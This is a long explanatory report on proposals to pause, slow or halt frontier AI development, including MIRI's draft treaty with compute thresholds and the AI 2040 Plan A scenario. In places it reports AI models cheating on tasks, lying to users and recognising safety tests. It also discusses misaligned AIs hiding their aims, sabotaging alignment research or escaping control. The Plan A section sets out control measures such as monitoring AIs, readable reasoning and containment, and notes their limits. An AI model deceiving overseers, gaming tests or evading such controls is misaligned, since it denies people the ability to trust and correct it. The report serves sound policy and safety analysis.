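# Forgoing AI development for a long period: the case for it, what it would require, and how to prepare

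## What it would mean to forgo AI development

Forgoing AI development means choosing, for a long period, not to build AI systems more capable than today's. The idea concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Advocates of a long stop worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect frontier development to end in superintelligence, and they doubt that anyone yet knows how to control such a system.

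Restraint covers any deliberate limit on building more capable AI. It can range from one company's decision to wait six weeks to a treaty that forbids the work for decades.

### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. To train the model, developers run an enormous body of text and other data through it, compare its predictions with what follows, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. This first stage, called pretraining, gives the model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the slowest and most expensive part of the process. In later stages, developers reward the model for the behaviour they want, such as writing code that runs or refusing to help with a weapon.

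Training an AI model requires data, algorithms and compute, which means computing capacity, chiefly specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. People who want to limit training tend to look at compute first because it is bulky and hard to hide. Data and algorithms can be sent as files, but a frontier training run needs a vast number of chips working together. The philosopher Wesley Holliday notes in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, at the Stargate facility in Texas. A few firms also dominate much of the supply chain for such chips.

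A fixed limit on chips restrains AI development less with each year that work on methods continues, because better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in early 2025 released a model that rivaled the best American ones, reportedly after using a fraction of the computing power.

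When training ends, the developer has a finished model. Running that model is called inference, and it happens every time somebody asks ChatGPT a question.

### Stopping training and stopping use

Training and inference are separate activities, so a government could forbid one and leave the other alone. Rodriguez thinks many people miss this and imagine someone shutting down ChatGPT. If every developer stopped building stronger models tomorrow, the public could keep using the current ones, businesses could keep finding uses for them, and researchers could keep studying them.

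If frontier training stopped, society would keep its existing AI models but forgo their successors. A programmer who writes code with GPT-6 Astra could still use it ten years from now, but OpenAI would not train GPT-6.5 or anything after it. She would go without a better model that made fewer mistakes and finished longer jobs alone. People disagree about how much such successors would be worth. Rodriguez believes that today's models could already transform science and medicine and that users have barely begun to exploit them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects far more from continued development. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a ten-year stop would mean that some people die of diseases AI could have cured.

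Some researchers want to build the separation of training from use into the hardware. In October 2026, more than two dozen academics from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Holliday, a co-author, told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict certain operations that training depends on, so even a large stock of them would be of little practical use for training a successor to Astra. The chips could also block unapproved models from running.

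In practice, inference can be a form of development, because developers now use finished models in the research that produces the next ones. For this reason, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A ban that covered only large training runs would still allow such research, so companies could end the ban with much better methods than they had when it began. Even a company that postpones pretraining may continue smaller experiments and make up part of the delay, as UA.News reports of Anthropic.

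Some proposals would halt the deployment of AI systems as well as their development. Barnett and Scher (2025) propose this for frontier systems in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned for years about smarter-than-human AI. Most restraint is meant to buy time for safety research, but a shutdown of nearly all AI work could stop that research too, as Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.

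### Slowdown, pause and halt

A slowdown lowers the pace of frontier development. A pause stops it for a planned period, and a halt stops it until stated conditions hold.

Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, though he expects that progress will still seem fast. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this misjudges the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he wrote that Amodei would brake to 50 when the only safe course is to stop the car. After reading Amodei's more detailed proposals in November, he changed the 50 to 85. His argument depends on how much tests and research can reveal about the dangers ahead. Slowing down gives developers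 time to avoid the dangers they can detect, but if they can detect none, it only postpones the disaster.

A pause ends after a fixed time, such as six months, even if nobody has solved the problem that prompted it. The halt that Barnett and Scher propose would instead last until researchers were justifiably confident that AI development could resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades, and the halt would be permanent if researchers never reached that confidence.

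Actual rules can mix these forms. Rodriguez discusses a safety checkpoint, under which companies carry on until a model reaches some dangerous capability, such as great skill at hacking, and must then prove that they can control it before making it more capable. A company that has its proof ready loses almost no time, but if the proof takes years, the checkpoint becomes a halt. Nobody has a convincing proof. GPT-6 Astra could identify safety tests as tests around half the time, so its good behavior in them is weak evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. A checkpoint also takes effect only once a nearly dangerous model exists, and hackers might steal it. A speed limit would take effect earlier. Governments would cap the compute that a company may use to train a single model and raise the cap slowly, though better algorithms would weaken the cap by letting companies train more capable models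 with the same compute.

OpenAI has suggested another form, which would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits that could loosen as safety measures improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before moving from one capability threshold to the next. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The proposal would limit development without stopping it, and the essay calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to NDTV Profit, Altman and Brockman also say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

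### One actor or many, by choice or under enforcement

A company or country can restrain itself alone, and Carlsmith describes two ways to do it. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead" by using its advantage over rivals to do safety work, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Acting alone requires no one else's agreement and creates no central authority over AI. But burning a lead gives a developer only as much time as it is ahead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a developer drops out, the danger from those still in the race remains.

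This is why there is interest in collective restraint, where several actors slow down together. Such restraint may still be voluntary. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, recalls that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did likewise. Hunt adds that he sees no sign of companies managing this by themselves.

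Enforcement is easier to imagine within one country than between several. A national government can bind every company under its law, and Carlsmith compares the case to nuclear power and commercial flight, where operators already have to demonstrate safety in detail. He would make it illegal for a developer to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear standards. No authority has comparable power over states, so enforcement between them would have to come from treaties, from inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or from measures such as export controls that some countries impose on others. States might also hold each other back without any agreement. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which AI advances slowly because each power threatens to sabotage its rivals' projects, but they are uncertain how stable such a world would be.

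These distinctions matter little for a stop of a few weeks, but a ten-year stop would have to bind every actor able to build frontier AI, because one capable developer outside it could undo everyone else's effort.

### From six months to decades

Early public demands to stop AI development were modest. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The laboratories continued training and produced stronger models.

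Late in 2025 a coalition of AI pioneers, Nobel laureates, policymakers and faith leaders called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Hunt reports two conditions for lifting it: scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the earlier demand, this one had no fixed term and applied only to superintelligence, not to every model above a given level. Both conditions must be met, so a superintelligence that scientists judged safe would still be forbidden if it lacked strong public support.

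In 2026, proposals appeared for stops lasting years. Some run to five years, and Holliday told Nautilus that the inference-only chip plan would involve a stop of "maybe 10 years." The longest estimate is from May 2025, when Barnett and Scher wrote of decades. The move to longer stops makes sense because six months is enough time to run more tests on an existing model, but not to replace the world's production of AI chips or to mature a science of AI safety that its own practitioners regard as young.

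### Why anyone would want it, and who disagrees

The case for forgoing AI development starts from alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Carlsmith argues that the attempt at alignment fails if developers at any stage lack the time to make sure that the next generation of systems will not destroy humanity, even if AI does most of the research. Failure may also be permanent. Hunt cites a December 2025 warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that named an irreversible loss of control over advanced AI as a worst case. Engineers in other fields learn from accidents, but AI developers could not learn from one that ended people's ability to intervene. This case assumes that loss of control is a realistic prospect, and estimates of its likelihood are personal judgements. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out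 humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, while Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks very small.

Responses to these premises fall into four positions. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt until developers can make AI safe, and a draft treaty for such a halt now exists. Others would slow development and include a planned pause, as in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. A third group opposes a long halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. The fourth position is to build the ability to halt before deciding whether to use it. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and Barnett and Scher, who also want the halt itself,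 call it an "Off Switch".

As of early December 2026, no government has ordered a halt to AI development. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants Washington to have the power to impose a temporary one, and that Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. In November, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow any global regulation that restrained the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials are discussing how to test models before release and how to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,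 Bessent says* reports that the two presidents have agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but it also quotes the US Treasury secretary insisting that American laboratories keep their lead.

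## The case for a halt until AI can be made safe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt frontier AI development until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, even if that takes decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. In November 2025 the institute's policy researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which gives the reasons for a halt and a draft treaty that governments could negotiate over.

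### Why the halt would have no end date

The argument starts with how little control developers have over what training produces. Engineers cannot adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal, or say with confidence how it will act in a situation unlike its training. Scher and colleagues see the results in today's models: users can still trick them into breaking their safety rules, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. MIRI argues that companies that cannot stop a chatbot from cheating are unlikely to control a system smarter than they are.

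Some people who build these systems accept that premise. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. People who agree about the problem can still disagree about what to do. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still opposes a long halt.

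Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive most of the harm that advanced AI might do, including economic upheaval, war and new biological weapons. Loss of control worries them more because people could not undo it. A system powerful enough to take over might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival. The hardest alignment problems may also appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

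Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They point out that people in the nuclear industry take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. No regulator would license a new reactor that engineers gave a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in the country, however cheap its electricity.

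The figure of 10 per cent comes from AI experts. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least that chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. Amodei has given 10 to 25 per cent for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. All of these numbers are opinions, since nobody has built a superintelligence, and the other 62 per cent of researchers in the survey either put the risk below 10 per cent or gave no such estimate. The comparison with reactors is also imperfect, because a regulator who rejects a reactor removes the danger it posed, whereas a halt on AI removes the danger only while everyone keeps to it.

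Scher and colleagues decline to set an end date for the halt because nobody knows how long alignment research will take. They accept that a five-year stop might reduce the risk substantially, but researchers might still lack a solution when it ended. Governments would then have to negotiate an extension under pressure or let companies resume work on systems that nobody could control. If the problem turned out to be easy, governments could end the halt early. Even then, Scher and colleagues expect leaders to want years to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power.

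MIRI also wants the halt to begin soon, because no test can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, an image Häggström later used against Amodei. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that because the critical thresholds are unknown, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely." Delay would make this harder, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control what people do with it as well as what they train next.

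A partial halt would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let other countries continue, the next competitor would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

### Where other experts disagree

Many experts who take the danger seriously doubt that a decades-long halt is necessary. They disagree with MIRI mainly about whether AI can help solve alignment. OpenAI once had a team devoted to automating alignment research, and doing so remains a central aim of Anthropic's alignment scientists. If AI systems could do decades of safety research in a year, a short pause might be enough.

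Scher and colleagues think this plan could work if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. The first AI systems able to do such research may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need either to trust the systems' work or to get useful work from systems they did not trust, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely. They acknowledge that they offer general intuitions about why alignment is hard, not a proof, and they leave the full defence to others. Someone who finds alignment more tractable could accept the rest of their argument and still favour a short pause.

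Another objection is that societies usually cope with dangerous technology by building defences and adapting. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are far cheaper than the defences against them. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, attacks may come before the defences are ready. For instance, AI systems could learn to hack power grids before engineers had finished securing them.

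Experts also disagree about whether superintelligence is near. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research run from 2028 to 2033. They think such systems could then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Anyone who expects progress to stall well short of that has less reason to support a halt now. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* notes that AI researchers still argue over how likely superhuman AI is and how anyone would build it.

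### The calls for a ban

Support for some kind of prohibition now extends well beyond MIRI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks, published the 30-word statement whose two conditions Hunt describes. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. Castanet also lists as signatories Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

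The signatories may not all have the same policy in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote when he signed that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone builds a technology that its developers think could end humanity.

In 2026 campaigners began to ask for laws. Hunt argued in February that Britain should lead the effort to secure an international moratorium. In June Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposed in Persuasion that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then seek an agreement with other countries. Countries that joined would use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. Miotti counted more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada calling for binding limits.

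The campaign gained attention in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." That month the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes it as the world's first such bill. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with the same aim. Miotti also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop." Vance's remark was not a policy, though, and two months later Trump rejected any global regulation that would restrain AI.

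Some campaigners worry that milder measures will replace a ban. Like Häggström, Miotti rejects a mere slowdown, which he says would not reduce the threat. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act before another warning shot. After world leaders discussed the AI race at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination in *Statement*, but wrote that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

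The proposals also differ in how much they would stop. Miotti says a ban on superintelligence would leave companies free to develop other AI for defence and economic competitiveness. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a moratorium on all frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The narrower ban is easier to support, but officials would have to decide which projects it covers. MIRI doubts that anyone can tell in advance which training run will lead to superintelligence, so its draft treaty would stop far more AI development.

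### What the draft agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so they use the amount of computing as a proxy. Their proposed treaty would treat any project that exceeded the computing limits without permission as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its developers intended.

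The main limit on a single training run is 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. A lower limit applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

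By mid-2025, developers had already built between 50 and 100 models that would exceed the treaty's main limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what the treaty would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train their equivalents from scratch. The cap on post-training would stop developers from substantially improving the existing ones.

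The authors would rather limit what a model can do than the computing used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They set the limit low to leave a margin for error and for better methods. By the estimate they cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about fifteen months. The draft would therefore also restrict some research and let officials lower the thresholds. The thresholds are now a year old, so adopting them today would allow more capable models than the authors had in mind.

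A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the computing required. It could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, so either country could block a medium-sized training run anywhere in the coalition. Officials could also stop a run midway if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

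Limits on training do little if people can train in secret, so the draft also covers chips. Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hobbyist could train small models without supervision, but an illegal run on such a cluster would be very slow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the main limit in under three hours.

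Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, subject to inspection, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely, much as cloud computing customers do now.

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, and both would have to agree to any new decision. A technical body would handle the daily work under a director-general appointed by the Council. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Scher and colleagues give the two countries this much power because they lead in AI and because a small council can act quickly. Other countries could join the coalition and suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them.

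Countries would have a strong reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

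### What people could still do

People could keep using existing models if the chips stayed under supervision. Scher and colleagues also want to protect AI built for particular tasks, such as diagnosing illness, discovering drugs or modelling the climate. The technical body could make exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars, even for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track them, although the Council could cap annual production to stop countries from stockpiling chips for a later race. Scher and colleagues considered banning new chips altogether but decided against it because chips have large benefits when used safely.

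This makes the halt narrower than a shutdown of all AI, but stricter than a ban on superintelligence alone. A company that wanted only to build a somewhat better general-purpose chatbot would usually have to stop.

### How the halt could end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits. Alignment research should be a mature field that has been solving related problems for years, with an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. Any further development might take place within a globally monitored project. Leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

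These are proposals for discussion, and the draft treaty contains no such test. The agreement would last indefinitely unless the Executive Council agreed to change it, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt after scientists thought it safe to resume. The proposed list also leaves out public support, which was a condition in the October 2025 statement.

During the halt, researchers could build a track record only by testing their methods on existing models and on new ones that the treaty allowed. Yet Scher and colleagues believe that the hardest problems will appear only in more capable systems. Success with the permitted models would be weak evidence about superintelligence unless researchers also understood why their methods should carry over. Eventually somebody would have to build a more capable system to find out whether the methods worked on it. A monitored project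 could take that step more carefully than companies racing each other, but it could not remove the risk.

### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, under the agreement, people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would bear heavy costs. Inspections might also expose commercial or military secrets.

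Advocates of this halt accept that governments could abuse powers to monitor training, centralise chips and track researchers. They think the alternative is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it, with little public oversight. They would limit the danger by defining the new powers narrowly and sharing control of them between countries. But those safeguards would have to last for decades, through changes of government in both countries on the Council.

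The political obstacles are just as serious. Scher and colleagues say there is not yet the will to adopt the treaty, and they propose building up to it in stages. They cite many arms-control agreements as precedents, but Scher cautions against being too reassured by them. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI. Most countries already considered chemical and biological weapons dangerous when they banned them, but many people expect AI to make them richer. Scher also mentions the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Annual sales of those chemicals were around $10 billion, while investors valued Nvidia alone at $4 trillion in 2025. Sales and stock-market value are different measures, but the economic interests in AI are clearly much larger.

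The plan also has technical weaknesses. Scher calls checking compliance with the research ban one of its weak points. The draft gives countries 120 days to bring every cluster above the 16-chip limit into monitored facilities, but the authors' timetable allows up to two years to find the smallest of them. They also admit that the agreement depends on AI continuing to need large numbers of specialised chips. Even if it does, a country that kept its chips could quickly resume forbidden development to gain a lead. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time this takes to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve.

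The draft's treatment of existing models is its most dated part. In August 2025 Scher knew of no dangerous model, so he thought it safe to ban large training runs and let people keep running existing models. Since then, Miotti reports in Persuasion, Anthropic has withheld a model called Mythos from wide release because it can carry out cyberattacks. Developers also use finished models to help create new ones. Governments that wanted a halt now would have to decide which models people could run and for what purposes. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive controls and were unsure how difficult the monitoring would be.

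They do not promise that the agreement would last as long as alignment research needs. A country outside the agreement might refuse to stop, or a member might run a secret project. If leaders suspected that someone else was close to superintelligence, and had no way to stop them, they would have to either keep to a failing agreement or abandon it to build superintelligence themselves.

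## The case for a slowdown with a planned pause

Some people share MIRI's fear of superintelligence but doubt that governments could sustain a halt for decades. They would slow AI development, let it continue under supervision to a chosen level, and pause there while researchers and the AI systems available by then work on alignment. The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published in July 2026 and calls Plan A. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Millions of people read it, including Vice President Vance.

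Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes American leaders make only good decisions. Other governments in the story act as they normally would, and obstruct the United States when that suits them.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. After a series of alarming models in the late 2020s, the US government concludes that it has lost control of events. It fears that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone, so in 2029 the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China accepts partly because it also worries about losing control and partly because it is losing the race, so it would benefit from a rule that keeps the two countries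 level.

The deal starts with a temporary stop to training. Meanwhile, the two governments trace nearly all the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. When that system is ready, training resumes. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba build and sell models, but the models must stay below a capability limit that the two governments raise together.

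The deal is mainly meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as his median date for AI that can fully automate this research. Under Plan A, AI would improve each year at a rate closer to its past pace.

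Even so, people would live through faster change than at any time in history. The economy would grow by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs. The government would pay everyone a citizens' dividend, which, according to Alexander, would rise from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

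In 2035 the governments stop raising the ceiling. By then the best AI systems match the top human experts and work faster and more cheaply. For the next five years, companies are allowed to run more of these systems but not to build smarter ones. By 2040 researchers are confident that the systems are aligned, and governments give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, so that nobody can stage a coup or start a war. People continue to make ordinary policy. Soon afterwards the AIs start building superintelligence.

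The scenario's five-year pause is a guess at how long the research would take. 80,000 Hours notes that Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Alexander says the quick restart in 2040 is mainly for the sake of the story, and he thinks that if aligned AIs wanted until 2100 to be certain, people should give them that long. So in practice the pause, like the halt that MIRI wants, would last until a condition was met. The two camps disagree about how capable AI should become before the stop and whether AI should help to meet the condition.

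### Why they would pause at expert level

Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone would probably not solve alignment in ten years. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers of human ability, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years if they were honest. A pause at today's level of AI would give researchers time, but the AIs helping them would be much weaker.

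A pause above expert level would come too late, because the plan relies on "control", researchers' term for measures that stop an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. As Alexander describes these measures, the AIs run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and guards search everyone who enters or leaves. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything these systems do and alert people to anything suspicious. The systems reason in text that monitors can read. Researchers also create some misaligned models on purpose, under very tight security, to see whether they could hack or talk their way out.

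Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a co-author wrote that control should work up to about the level of top human experts, so the scenario stops there.

Control might prevent an escape, but it would not guarantee good research. A misaligned AI could give its supervisors an alignment method with a hidden flaw. So the AIs would first help people build honest, cooperative expert-level systems by studying how models work internally, improving their data and redesigning their training. Vast numbers of these more trustworthy systems would then try to design a new kind of AI that people could understand thoroughly, or even prove safe.

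Scher and colleagues doubt that developers could trust such work. Plan A's answer is to give researchers years to establish that trust, without rivals pressing them to cut corners. Kokotajlo agrees that a few months would be hopeless. A clever misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so ordinary testing could miss the most dangerous failures. Researchers might also have to abandon a training run and start again with a different design, perhaps several times.

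### Repeated checks instead of one pause

Carlsmith argues that restraint should consist of repeated checks at each level of capability, not one pause, because rushing a single generation of AI could lead to a loss of control. Nobody knows in advance which step will be the hard one. Suppose researchers spend five years making expert-level AI trustworthy, and the next generation uses a design whose reasoning people cannot read. Much of the earlier evidence of trustworthiness would no longer apply, and a plan with only one pause would already have used that pause.

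If an independent party had to certify every step, governments would not have to pick the right level for a pause a decade in advance. But officials would have to be willing to refuse permission many times. Each time, the developer could point to all the earlier steps that had gone well.

Kokotajlo also expects developers to need several stops on the way to superintelligence. Plan A's ceiling could provide these stops, since the two governments must agree each time they raise it. The scenario gives less detail on how they would reach agreement. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute but contains no procedures for making decisions, which makes it "only half of a deal." Carlsmith's checks would need such procedures even more, along with agreed standards and a body to apply them.

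### Why they want open research and many developers

Under Plan A, companies would publish how they design, train and align their models, and others could see what happened in their research data centres. Customers' conversations would stay private, and companies would not release the weights of their best models. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, this openness is the plan's "beating heart", because it would lead to the rules. Governments would look at each other's research and discuss banning any project that one of them objected to.

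Openness would let outside researchers spot unsafe practices and contribute to safety work. It would also let the public check which values a company was training into its AI. Kokotajlo worries that a company could otherwise give a popular chatbot a slight political bias and swing an election without anyone noticing.

Companies would also have less reason to look for better methods if they had to give them to their rivals. The paper presents this as a benefit because progress would then come mainly from adding chips. Governments can count chips and destroy them if the deal fails, but they cannot take back an idea that everyone has read.

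Some readers think the plan underestimates the danger of publishing ideas. A researcher might discover a method that lets a small group build superintelligence on modest hardware, out of sight of inspectors in the large data centres. One commenter would restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearance, as governments do with nuclear weapons research. An author replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks, but was open to stricter limits if governments became willing to impose them. According to another commenter, one author conceded on a podcast that slowing research would depend mainly on regulation.

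Under the plan, several companies and countries would also develop expert-level AI at about the same time. Kokotajlo fears that otherwise one to three companies could take over nearly all jobs while choosing their AIs' values in secret. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less reason to care about them. He thinks that if many firms sold similar systems under strict disclosure rules, AI would become more like packaged food with a list of ingredients.

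The drawback is that more developers would be close to superintelligence if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo estimates that they might also have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when it began, so the new race would be faster than the old one. Plan A tries to prevent this by making progress reversible. Countries would put new data centres where a rival could destroy them, and everyone would expect that to happen if the deal ended. If that threat failed, the deal would have left the world in more danger.

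### Why they would not stop completely

The scenario includes a complete shutdown as an alternative, which the authors call Plan S. They expect it to break down before anyone has solved alignment. Alexander points to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If governments stopped all development and their agreement collapsed after fifteen years, companies would resume the race without the expert-level AI researchers that Plan A would have given them.

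Cheating would also get easier with time. Alexander assumes that each country might hide about 1.5 per cent of its compute, and he reports that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate of more than a decade comes from the Plan A team's own model, and *additional research for plan a* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Even without a secret project, better chips and methods might eventually let someone train a dangerous system on a university's computers.

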